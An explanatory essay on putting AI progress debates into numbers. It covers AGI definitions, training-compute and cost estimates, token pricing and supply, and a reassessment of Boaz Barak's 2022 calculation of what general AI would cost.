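# Can debates about AI progress be settled with numbers?

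## What does it mean to put an argument about AI into numbers?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Researchers have argued for decades about whether anyone will build one, how soon, and what would follow. Much of the recent argument has been about scaling, which means improving AI systems by making them larger and training them on more data with more computing power. Putting these disputes into numbers means restating them as questions about costs, growth rates, test scores or dates, so that people who disagree can at least see where their estimates differ.

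In June 2022 the computer scientist Boaz Barak worked through some very rough estimates of what scaling would involve in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*. He hoped mainly to move people from general philosophical argument to "quantitative questions that have numerical answers", rather than to any particular conclusion.

He was reacting to a heated debate. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had just presented Gato, a single system that could do hundreds of tasks, from controlling a robot arm to writing poetry. In *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*, The Next Web quoted Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind, as saying, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Gato was still unreliable, brilliant one moment and uncomprehending the next.

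In June Marcus had a similar dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander. For *My Bet*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander took nine prompts that had made GPT-2, an early language model from the company OpenAI, produce nonsense for Marcus, and ran them on a recent version of its successor, GPT-3. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marks. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that the next model solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. But Marcus thought the models had no internal picture of the world and that the newer ones had merely seen more text, and Alexander conceded that correcting every example would not prove Marcus wrong. More examples could not settle the dispute, because Alexander was predicting that particular mistakes would go away and Marcus was explaining why mistakes happen. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in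 an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, thought the concept of general intelligence was itself meaningless.

Numbers can only help if the two sides disagree about facts. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, argues that they often do, even when they seem to disagree about values. It compares two forecasts from 2023. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the sun's entire energy output. The economist Tyler Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to annual US growth. People with such different expectations will find each other's policies baffling, whatever their values.

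### Four meanings of "general AI"

Barak's first difficulty was that people used "AGI" for quite different things. He listed four:

- **Passing tests.** A system gets perfect scores on school and IQ tests and passes a Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's.
- **Replacing many workers.** A system can function as an above-average worker in many industries. Barak allowed a restriction to remote jobs, which leaves robotics out of it.
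- **Wide deployment.** AI has actually replaced a large fraction of people at work, or radically changed what they do.
- **The extreme scenarios.** These include consciousness, malice and superintelligence.

He thought only worker replacement and wide deployment were suitable for calculation. He dismissed passing tests as more of a "parlor trick". Early AI researchers had underestimated how well machines would do on specific benchmarks and overestimated what success would imply. They expected a champion chess program to be generally intelligent, and it wasn't. He set aside the extreme scenarios as too speculative to quantify for now.

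The two middle meanings are tractable because both involve costs that can be estimated. A system that costs too much to train will never exist, and one that costs far more per hour than a person won't spread through the economy. Barak could therefore use training cost as a proxy for the difficulty of a proof of concept, and running cost as a proxy for the difficulty of deployment. He himself called this simplification optimistic and unrealistic. He also held that worker replacement and wide deployment are necessary steps toward anything more extreme. That claim seems less secure, because an AI could in principle become very good at research long before most firms had reorganised their work around it.

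How a term is defined can change the answer by years. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, has separate questions about the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI, each with its own criteria. In June 2026 the median forecasts were June 2028 for "weakly general" AI and February 2033 for "general" AI.

### Compute and scale

Most quantitative arguments about AI use the same few units. A language model is a very large mathematical function containing adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. It processes text in *tokens*, which average about three quarters of an English word. *Training* adjusts the parameters until the model predicts its training text well. *Inference* is the use of the finished model. Both use computation, or *compute*, usually measured in *FLOPs*. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication.

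A simple rule connects these quantities. As Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains (Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI), running a token through a standard model takes about two FLOP per parameter. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters and costs about twice as much again. That makes six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

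Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a single pass through a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating one token with the trained model takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the training run uses as much computation as generating three trillion tokens. Some newer designs activate only part of the model for each token, so only the active parameters count in these estimates.

Numbers this large are easiest to compare in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. On a *logarithmic scale*, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000. Barak observed that performance often grows with the logarithm of a model's size. On one group of tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, he found that scores rose about four points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, a model a thousand times larger would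 score about twelve points more. He thought a virtual sixth-grader was more likely to become a virtual seventh-grader within a year than the virtual Einstein some people expect. But he added that the largest models of the time were improving faster than this simple extrapolation suggested.

The same relation explains how computing power can grow exponentially while ability improves steadily. Suppose a score equals *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute), and compute grows tenfold every *T* years. The score then rises in a straight line, by *b* points every *T* years. Barak's *The shape of AGI* (2023) puts *T* at five to ten years for the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and treats the relation between compute and capability as very uncertain. But whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the measure. Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) describes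 "exponential improvements in capabilities". It cites two measures that, unlike some test scores, have no ceiling of 100: company revenue and the length of the tasks that AI can complete, as plotted in a well-known graph from the evaluation group METR.

AI progress depends on better methods as well as more hardware. *Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new training method gets the same result with a quarter of the FLOP, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a laboratory that adopts the new method and also buys ten times the compute has forty times the effective compute. "Scaling" can therefore mean adding chips or increasing effective compute, and only the second includes better methods.

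### From a sentence to a numerical question

In 2022, people were making claims like "Scaling will soon produce an AI that can replace an office worker." Turning such a claim into a numerical question takes five steps: defining the claim precisely, choosing an observable quantity, estimating that quantity with an error range, stating the assumption that connects it to the claim, and saying beforehand what result would count against the claim.

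Nearly every word in the sentence needs a more precise definition. "Soon" needs a date. "Office worker" might become Barak's above-average worker in remote jobs. "Replace" could mean doing most of the tasks while a person checks the results, or being what the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner calls a "drop-in remote worker", which joins a company like a new employee and completes projects alone. "Scaling" is the hardest to define. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, objected to Alexander's prediction that AGI would be a "descendant" of the methods behind GPT-3. If the first AGI turned out to be half language model and half symbolic reasoning system, both men could claim to have been right. A usable version of the claim might be that by the end of 2030, a system that differs from today's mainly in its effective compute will do ordinary remote office jobs for a year, with no more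 supervision than a new employee gets and at no greater cost.

Nobody can observe that yet, so we need a quantity to track in the meantime. One candidate is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Remote Labor Index*. It has 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web applications, and the median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. Its main measure is the automation rate, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines as the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's.

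A different measure gives a very different impression. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best two satisfied an average of 65% of the marking scheme. Partial success counts towards that score, whereas a freelance project on the index passes or fails as a whole. Even so, when Hong (2026) tried six models on such tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

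Suppose the disputants agree to use the index. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gives its best result as 2.5% in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Fable 5 held the top score. The second figure comes from an incomplete test, which US export controls interrupted after 218 of the 240 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 新智元. Fable 5's rate would have been 14.6% if it had failed all the missing projects and about 24% if it had passed them all. Treating the projects as a random sample of freelance work adds a sampling error of roughly five percentage points in either direction.

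A claim about *scaling* has a worse problem, because some unknown part of the rise comes from a better set-up around the model and more spending on each attempt. In the July round, the Center for AI Safety used a new set-up in which a second AI agent plays a demanding client and sends work back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

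The fourth step is to state the *bridging assumption*, the premise that connects the quantity measured to the claim in dispute. Here it would be that a system able to complete most freelance projects could also hold down an office job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reject that inference for this index and two similar ones, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike a job. Barak had given a numerical reason for caution in 2022. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has only a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of completing twenty steps without a mistake. That calculation also has a bridging assumption, that mistakes are independent and the system can't notice and repair them.

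Predicting a date also requires assuming a shape for the trend. The rate multiplied by about 6.4 between October and July. Another increase by the same factor would take it past 100% by the spring of 2027, which is impossible, so the growth has to slow at some point. A straight line through the same two points reaches 100% around 2030 or 2031. Two data points are too few to show which curve is right.

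The last step is to state what result would count against the claim. Its defender might agree to give it up if effective compute grows a hundredfold and the automation rate, measured in the same set-up, stays below 50%. Marcus made a similar offer from the other side of the debate. He promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a future GPT-10, identical to GPT-3 except for its size, could read whole novels and watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. Pinker objected that it made no sense in science to settle permanently on a single benchmark for an empirical question, and he saw Marcus's examples as probes of a hypothesis about how the mind works. His objection is reasonable for a theory of language, because better tests keep arriving. But a claim that something will happen "soon" needs a test fixed in advance, because otherwise the person making it can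 always avoid being proved wrong by picking a new test afterwards.

When a prediction fails, we also have to work out which step was wrong. If the automation rate reached 90% as forecast but companies still employed the same people to do the same work, the mistake would be in the assumption linking the rate to employment.

### Measured, estimated and believed

The figures in these arguments have different origins. The 16.1% is a measurement, made by people who looked at the work and counted. Measurements have their own flaws. Scale Labs, which helped to develop the index, has three evaluators vote on each project and reports 94.4% agreement between them. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because when almost every project fails, as happened at the launch, evaluators will agree most of the time by default. The choice of evaluator matters even more. When the Center for AI Safety tried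 AI evaluators in place of people, the AI evaluators overstated the rate of one model, GPT-5.5, almost threefold.

Other figures express a person's degree of belief. Alexander ended *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* with five predictions and a confidence level for each, including a 40% chance that AGI will arrive without any further paradigm shift. Marcus replied that he put the chance of needing one at 90%, compared with the 60% implied by Alexander's figure. So both thought a paradigm shift more likely than not, even though they had spent the month arguing in public. They were further apart on whether AI would need explicit manipulation of symbols, at 80% and 34%. Aaronson remarked that the two sides differed much less in their probabilities than in their rhetoric, which is probably the best reason to write such numbers down.

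A stated probability doesn't show how it was reached. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gives a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years or so, but also criticizes that figure for combining things its author has a model of with things he doesn't, such as how many people will be doing original research by then. The Metaculus medians pool well over a thousand such judgements, and although pooling may well improve them, they are still judgements rather than observations.

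Some estimates fall between measurement and belief because they are calculated partly from assumptions. When a developer doesn't publish its training compute, Epoch AI may estimate it by multiplying the number of chip-days by the chip's peak speed and by the fraction of that speed the developer probably achieved. For one OpenAI image model, 2,500 chip-days at 125 trillion FLOP per second and 30% utilisation come to about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 30% is a mild assumption, since large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50%.

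Epoch AI gives its estimates of training compute a 90% confidence range: a factor of 3 either way when it is confident, 10 when the estimate is likely, and 31 when it is speculative. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because the details of the model's training come from secondhand reports. In *The shape of AGI*, Barak used round numbers of 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 10²³ for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and concluded that a hundredfold increase in compute had produced roughly the difference between a high-school student and a college student. With a factor of 31 either way, the range around 10²⁵ runs from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶. At the bottom of that range, the same improvement would have taken only about three times the compute of GPT-3.5.

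## How well are compute, cost and throughput known?

When a developer publishes the details of its model, outsiders can work out the training compute in two ways, and their estimates are much more precise than those for GPT-4.

### Training compute

One way to estimate training compute is to count operations. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, gives enough detail to do this. It reports training on batches of 25,000 tokens for 300,000 steps, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. Epoch AI adds up the operations in each layer and gets 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP to run one token through the model. Tripling that to include the backward pass, then multiplying by 7.5 billion, gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The shortcut of 6 × parameters × tokens gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the model's 213 million parameters. This estimate is higher mainly because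 some of those parameters are a table for looking up words, which takes almost no computation.

The other way is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time, as Epoch did for OpenAI's image model. One chip in that example does about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a day, so it could have trained the first transformer in a little over two days. Epoch prefers to count operations where it can, because outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation. For closed models, though, the only information available may be secondhand reports about the hardware.

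When even those are missing, Epoch sometimes infers a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with the scores of models whose compute it knows. This is reasonable as a last resort, but the resulting estimates can't serve as evidence that more compute produces better scores, and Epoch warns against including them in that kind of analysis.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models (the most advanced of their time) has grown 5× a year since 2020. The 90% confidence range is 4× to 6×. Over five years, compute would increase about a thousandfold at 4× a year and nearly eight thousandfold at 6×. The largest known training run Epoch lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 70 million times the compute used to train the first transformer. Epoch has little data on closed frontier models after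 early 2025, so the present growth rate is partly an extrapolation.

Some of the growth in training compute comes from longer training runs, which probably can't keep getting longer. Training times have grown by about 1.4× a year, but Epoch thinks runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and frontier models would reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year.

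### The cost of a training run

Epoch puts growth in training cost at 3.5× a year, which fits its other figures fairly well. Chip performance per dollar has improved by 1.49× a year since 2023, so a fivefold increase in compute over a year should raise the cost about 3.4×.

The trend of 3.5× growth a year fits less well with the costs of actual runs. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch's database up to July 2026. The record is in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, whereas the trend would have multiplied that cost by about 65 over the same period. Either costs have grown more slowly than the trend, or the database is missing the most expensive recent runs. Missing runs seem likely to explain at least part of the gap, given how little the leading companies now publish.

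"The cost of a model" can also be defined in several ways. Epoch's main method counts the energy and the wear on the hardware during the final run. When Epoch also counted research staff, they made up 29–49% of the development cost, while energy was only 2–6%. Leaving out experiments makes an even bigger difference. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of the models it released. So two people who agree on every fact can still disagree tenfold about what a model cost. Total spending on computing, which includes the cost of serving customers, is much larger again. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

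### Why the price of a token is not its cost

Token prices are public. In May 2026, OpenAI charged about $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, released that April. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, cost $4. It was then the most capable open model (one that anyone can download) on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores. Both prices come from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

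An *agent*, an AI system that works through a long task in many steps, costs more than these list prices suggest because customers also pay for the tokens it reads. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend $300 a day on tokens. Epoch calculates that this budget buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi if an agent reads 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. That works out to $12 per million output tokens, three times the list price.

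*AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents account for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, compared with 1.4 trillion for human users. But the agents are mostly rereading text they have already processed, so a raw token count exaggerates how much work they do.

Most arguments about the spread of AI depend on how fast the price of a fixed level of ability falls. Kimi K2.6 scored close to GPT-5's August 2025 level, when GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens. The fall from $10 to Kimi K2.6's $4 in nine months is about 3.4× a year. This compares only one pair of models, and an equally good but cheaper one may have existed. Broader studies find faster declines. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites 5–10× a year from Gundlach and colleagues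 and an average of 13× from Emberson and Roodman. Epoch's estimates range from 9× to 900× a year, depending on the level of performance tracked.

These price declines don't measure how fast the cost of producing tokens falls. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware (about 1.5× a year) and more efficient algorithms (about 3×) together cut the computing cost of a fixed task by at least 4× a year. They attribute the faster fall in prices partly to competition and to better ways of serving models. Competition can lower prices only until sellers have no profit left to give up.

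Profit margins also distort price comparisons between models. Epoch guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges as gross margin, while Moonshot sells Kimi at close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 would cost about $15 per million output tokens to serve, roughly four times as much as Kimi, although its price is 7.5 times as high. Inferring the two models' relative size from their prices would then give an answer that is off by a factor of about two. Shortages can also move price and cost in opposite directions. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, while the chips kept improving.

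### How many workers could the chips run?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with the chips it had. Epoch divided the tokens available per second by the tokens per second needed for one worker's job.

Epoch estimated the first figure in two ways. One started from OpenAI's chips for running models, the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100s, which could do around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The other estimate started from usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for other customers, that comes to 20 trillion tokens. Epoch settled on 19 trillion a day, or about 220 million per second.

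The second figure is much harder to estimate. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, which is about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Chips run around the clock, so they can match that daily total at an average of 2.8 tokens per second. But a model may need many more tokens than a person for the same work. On software tasks that METR had timed, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour.

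| Assumption about one worker | Tokens per working day | Tokens per second, averaged over 24 hours | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses tokens at the speed of human thought | 240,000 | 2.8 | 80 million |
| Needs 100,000 tokens per hour of human work | 800,000 | 9.3 | 24 million |
| Needs 1 million tokens per hour of human work | 8 million | 93 | 2.4 million |

A tenfold change in the tokens a job needs changes the workforce tenfold, and better data on chips would do nothing to narrow it. Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available compute by a guess at the computing power of a human brain, gives only about 100,000. (Epoch's post calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000.)

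All these figures cover only tasks the AI can already do. Epoch points out that seven million workers who can't finish most projects are not equivalent to seven million employees.

A year later Epoch used a different method, which avoids the question of how many tokens a job needs. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run at once on the chips that manufacturers will ship from 2025 to 2027. They got 33 to 171 million for the best models and about 1.9 billion for a cheaper one, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Running day and night, the agents using the best models would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. But this method needs a different bridging assumption, that an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a person's. Some agents work much faster than people, and the quality of their work varies.

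Li and Bye also compared their result with revenue. If just a fifth of that computing power served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. So if the chips arrive on schedule, demand will have to grow even faster, prices will have to fall, or many of the agents will be idle.

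### World supply and demand for tokens

*Is a compute crunch coming?* extends the calculation to the whole world. To estimate supply, Epoch imagined Kimi K2.6 running on all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These chips sit in racks of 72. If a rack serves many users at once, and each sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, the rack needs about 1.5 milliseconds of computation per request, so in theory it can generate around 670,000 tokens per second. Real hardware is slower, and Epoch cut the estimate to 400,000 after fitting its model to 111 measured runs. With 48,000 racks, the total is roughly 20 billion tokens per second.

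The estimated supply depends heavily on prompt length. With requests of 128,000 tokens, which are realistic for long coding sessions, it falls to 500 million tokens per second. The rack has to process the longer prompt first, then use all of it again to generate each new token.

Demand is harder to estimate, because nobody publishes a world total of output tokens for models of a given size. Epoch started with the world's roughly 30 million software engineers and a survey in which 47% of developers said they used AI daily. It then assumed that these daily users all consumed as many tokens as staff at Meta, who averaged about a million output tokens a day, or as many as Apple's engineers could buy with their $300. This gives a range of 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second.

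Epoch reports the full twentyfold range. Giving only the midpoint, 900 million, would have looked more precise but hidden how different the answers implied by the two companies are. The range estimates potential demand from only one profession, but a separate figure for actual use falls inside it. The newsletter Exponential View estimates that providers process about 5 billion tokens per second in total, most of them input. At eight input tokens for each output token, that is about 560 million output tokens per second.

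Even these wide ranges help limit when a shortage could begin. Epoch estimates that demand is growing by about 10× a year and supply by 3.4×, so the ratio of demand to supply grows by about 2.9× a year. In the most favorable case, with 20 billion tokens of supply and 200 million of demand, the surplus would last a little over four years. In the least favorable case, demand is already eight times supply. If both trends continue, a shortage either exists now or will begin by about 2030. Supply may be growing faster than Epoch estimates. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6× while raw computing power grew 2.6×. If supply grew at 4.6× a year, the surplus in the most favorable case would last about six years.

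### From best known to least known

The table ranks the main quantities. The middle column gives the top of the plausible range divided by the bottom.

| Quantity | Width of the range | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| List price of a token | None | Developers publish it |
| World stock of working AI chips, end of 2025 | About 1.3-fold (12–16 million H100-equivalents) | Unknown delay between sale and use |
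| Annual growth in training compute | 1.5-fold (4–6×) | Few recent data on closed models |
| Training compute of a well-documented model | Up to 9-fold | Utilisation |
| Cost of developing a model | About 10-fold | Whether experiments count |
| World demand for tokens | 20-fold | How intensively people will use AI |
| Annual fall in the price of a fixed ability | 100-fold (9–900×) | Which ability one follows |
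| Training compute of a poorly documented model | Up to about 1,000-fold | Unpublished hardware and training time |
| Number of AI workers a company could run | About 750-fold | What counts as a worker's output |

The number of AI workers comes last, even though its range is slightly narrower than the one above it, because people would still disagree about how many tokens equal a day's work after full disclosure. A closed model's training compute has a true value that its developer knows, so disclosure would settle it.

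Most of the other missing facts are also known only to the companies. These include the size of their closed models, how many tokens they trained them on, what share of their traffic goes to small models, how long the typical prompt is, what margin they earn on each token, and how they divide their chips between research, training and customers. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, from which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) infers that it had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Google owned far more, perhaps 4 to 5 million, but has said only that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. The rest serves both DeepMind and products such as recommendation systems, so Epoch can't tell whether DeepMind had more or less computing power than OpenAI.

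## What did a 2022 calculation of the cost of general AI get right and wrong?

Barak based his 2022 calculation on the assumption, which he considered optimistic, that developers could build a system as productive as an above-average remote worker just by enlarging the language models of the day. He called the necessary size X trillion parameters and estimated what such a model would cost to train and run at 2022 prices. Google's PaLM had about half a trillion parameters, so X is also very roughly the factor by which models would have to grow. Barak thought that a system might never get built if it cost more than $100 billion to train, and that it was unlikely to replace people on a large scale if it cost $1,000 an hour to run.

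### How large would the model have to be?

Barak thought X would have to be at least 10 to 100. Part of his evidence was BIG-bench, where models still scored below 20 out of 100 on many tasks. PaLM's scores were rising by more than four points per tenfold increase in size. At only four points, going from 20 to 80 would take fifteen tenfold increases, which isn't feasible. Barak concluded that solving the whole benchmark would take at least ten times PaLM's size. That alone would make X about 5.

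Barak's other reasons for a larger X were less direct. A worker has to be reliable, and he expected that cutting the error rate by a factor of *k* would cost more than *k* times as much. A worker also has to remember last week and last year, while GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, about three pages. Finally, one estimate equated the human brain to 100 trillion parameters, though he called it hand-wavy. The range of 10 to 100 was therefore mostly a judgement, and he called it extremely rough.

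### The cost of training and running it

For training, Barak started from GPT-3, which he took to have 100 billion parameters and to have cost $5 million. Larger models also need more data. According to a well-known paper on a model called Chinchilla, developers should double the number of training tokens whenever they double a model's size. Ten times the parameters then means ten times the work per token and ten times as many tokens, or a hundred times the cost:

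training cost ≈ $500 million × X²

Estimates of GPT-3's cost ranged from $5 million to $20 million, and he used the lowest. He also rounded the model's size to 100 billion parameters when estimating training costs, but to 200 billion when estimating running costs. Using 200 billion for both would cut the training estimate to a quarter, while using $20 million would quadruple it, so the two choices cancel out.

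The running cost depends on how many runs of the model a dollar buys, with each run producing one token. Barak's evidence gave very different figures for GPT-3. The peak speed of an Nvidia chip that rented for about $1 an hour implied 5 million runs per dollar. Nvidia's measured speed for a much smaller model, scaled up, implied about 35,000. At OpenAI's list price, which also covered the prompt, a dollar could buy as few as ten runs if the prompt was long. Barak settled on 10,000/X runs per dollar, close to the estimate from the measured speed.

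People speak about 150 words a minute, or roughly 10,000 tokens an hour, so a model that only had to talk would cost $X an hour. To allow for hidden reasoning, and for making 10 to 100 attempts at an answer and choosing the best, Barak raised this to between $10X and $100X. (The repeated attempts alone account for the whole increase, so the range leaves nothing over for the reasoning.)

| X (trillions of parameters) | Training | One hour, speech only | One hour, with reasoning and repeated attempts |
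|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 million | $1 | $10–100 |
| 10 | $50 billion | $10 | $100–1,000 |
| 100 | $5 trillion | $100 | $1,000–10,000 |

On these figures, someone might pay to train a model with X = 10, but it would be expensive to use. A model with X = 100 would be too expensive to train or use.

Barak also named four technical obstacles: giving models a long memory without a huge increase in cost, avoiding the quadratic growth in training cost, finding enough data, and preventing errors from piling up over many steps.

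### Sparse models broke the link between size and cost

The companies behind the leading closed models keep their parameter counts secret, so we have to check the calculation against open models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It is a *mixture of experts*, which means its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. K3 uses 16 of 896 experts per token, so only 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total, are active for each token.

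Barak's formulas can't determine whether K3's X is 2.8 or 0.1, because they use one number for both a model's size and the work it does. That was possible with the dense models of 2022, in which every parameter helped process every token. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi and unrelated to Kimi, gives some idea of how much size and work can now differ. A sparse model with 36 billion parameters nearly matched a dense one with 32 billion, trained on the same data, while activating only a seventh as many parameters as the dense model. The sparse model also had a new attention design, which may explain part of the result.

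The effect on training costs is large. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with about a trillion parameters (so X is about 1), of which 32 billion are active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI converts this to dollars by dividing by the chip's speed and utilisation and multiplying by the rental price. If utilisation was 40% and an Nvidia H100 rented for $2 an hour, the run cost about $4.2 million, whereas Barak's formula gives $500 million.

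Cheaper computation accounts for about a factor of twelve in this gap. That reflects the formula's inputs and was hardly a mistake, since Barak had said he was using the hardware of the day. With the lower price of computation, his estimate would still be about $42 million. The remaining factor of ten comes from the structure of his formula. Sparsity cut the computation 31-fold, but training on about three times as many tokens as his scaling implies offset part of that reduction.

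The $4.2 million covers only the main training run. *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025) reports that the company's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, disowned a similar figure for K2's reasoning version. He said the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments were a major part of it.

Training costs don't always rise with the square of a model's size either. The K2 Team trained dense models of 3.7, 7 and 32 billion parameters on the same 22 trillion tokens, so the largest took about nine times as much computation as the smallest, rather than the 75 times the square rule gives. Because small models are cheap to run, a developer who expects heavy use may choose to train one for much longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. A commenter on Barak's post pointed out that the rule covered only the cost of training, not of using the model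 afterwards. Training for longer isn't the more efficient training method Barak had hoped for.

### The supply of data

In 2022, developers trained models on hundreds of billions of words, and Barak was too pessimistic in thinking they had nearly "maxed out" the available text. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training its larger model on 33 trillion tokens, or around 25 trillion words. On Barak's scaling, a model with X = 10 would need about 50 trillion tokens, only about 1.5 times as many.

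But not all of this growth came from human writing. About 10 trillion of the K2 Team's pre-training tokens were *synthetic*, meaning they were generated by software, usually another language model. The Kimi Team also used synthetic data, to get more out of the high-quality text available. Barak had suggested two other remedies: training on images and video, and training in program-generated simulations. Developers have since taken up both, so he was right about what they would turn to, though wrong about how soon text would run short.

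### Long context

K3 can process 1,048,576 tokens at once, 512 times as many as GPT-3. A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so 512 times the length means about 260,000 times as many comparisons. Barak had warned of this increase, but he wrote that it would require a larger model, when it mainly requires more computation and memory.

DeepSeek-AI calls the quadratic growth in computation a "prohibitive bottleneck" for very long texts, which supports Barak. The company responded by compressing the stored record of earlier tokens. With a million tokens of context, its larger V4 model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the stored record that the previous version, V3.2, needed. Moonshot took a different approach with K3. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that most of the model's attention layers keep a fixed-size summary instead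 of a record that grows with every token. Barak had mentioned that researchers were working on designs in which computation grows linearly or nearly linearly, so he identified both the obstacle and the likely way around it.

A long context still falls short of a colleague's memory. A million tokens is about 1,500 pages, while Barak's example of how much one person might write down was a 65,000-page diary. Agents partly make up for this by condensing their notes. In a web research test, Moonshot had K3 compress its context whenever it reached 300,000 tokens, and K3 did about as well as it did with the full million.

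Knowing an organisation is harder. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an agent with an 8-hour time horizon, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that take people eight hours, can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced professional's job. It performs more like a new hire or an outside contractor. Barak wrote in 2022 that nobody wants to keep simulating an employee's first day at work, but that is close to what companies can get.

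### Do errors compound?

In Barak's example, an agent that is 95% reliable at each step has about a 36% chance of getting through 20 steps. More generally, if the steps are independent and each goes right with probability *p*, an agent completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is only 0.6%. An ordinary working week surely contains more than 100 steps, so an agent like this would be nearly useless as an employee.

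Whether errors are independent matters more than it may seem. A model could fully understand 95% of its tasks and get every step of the others wrong. Its average accuracy per step would still be 95%, but it would complete 95% of its tasks whether they had 20 steps or 2,000. Real agents presumably fall somewhere between this case and fully independent errors, so we can't predict how they will do on long tasks from their accuracy on single steps.

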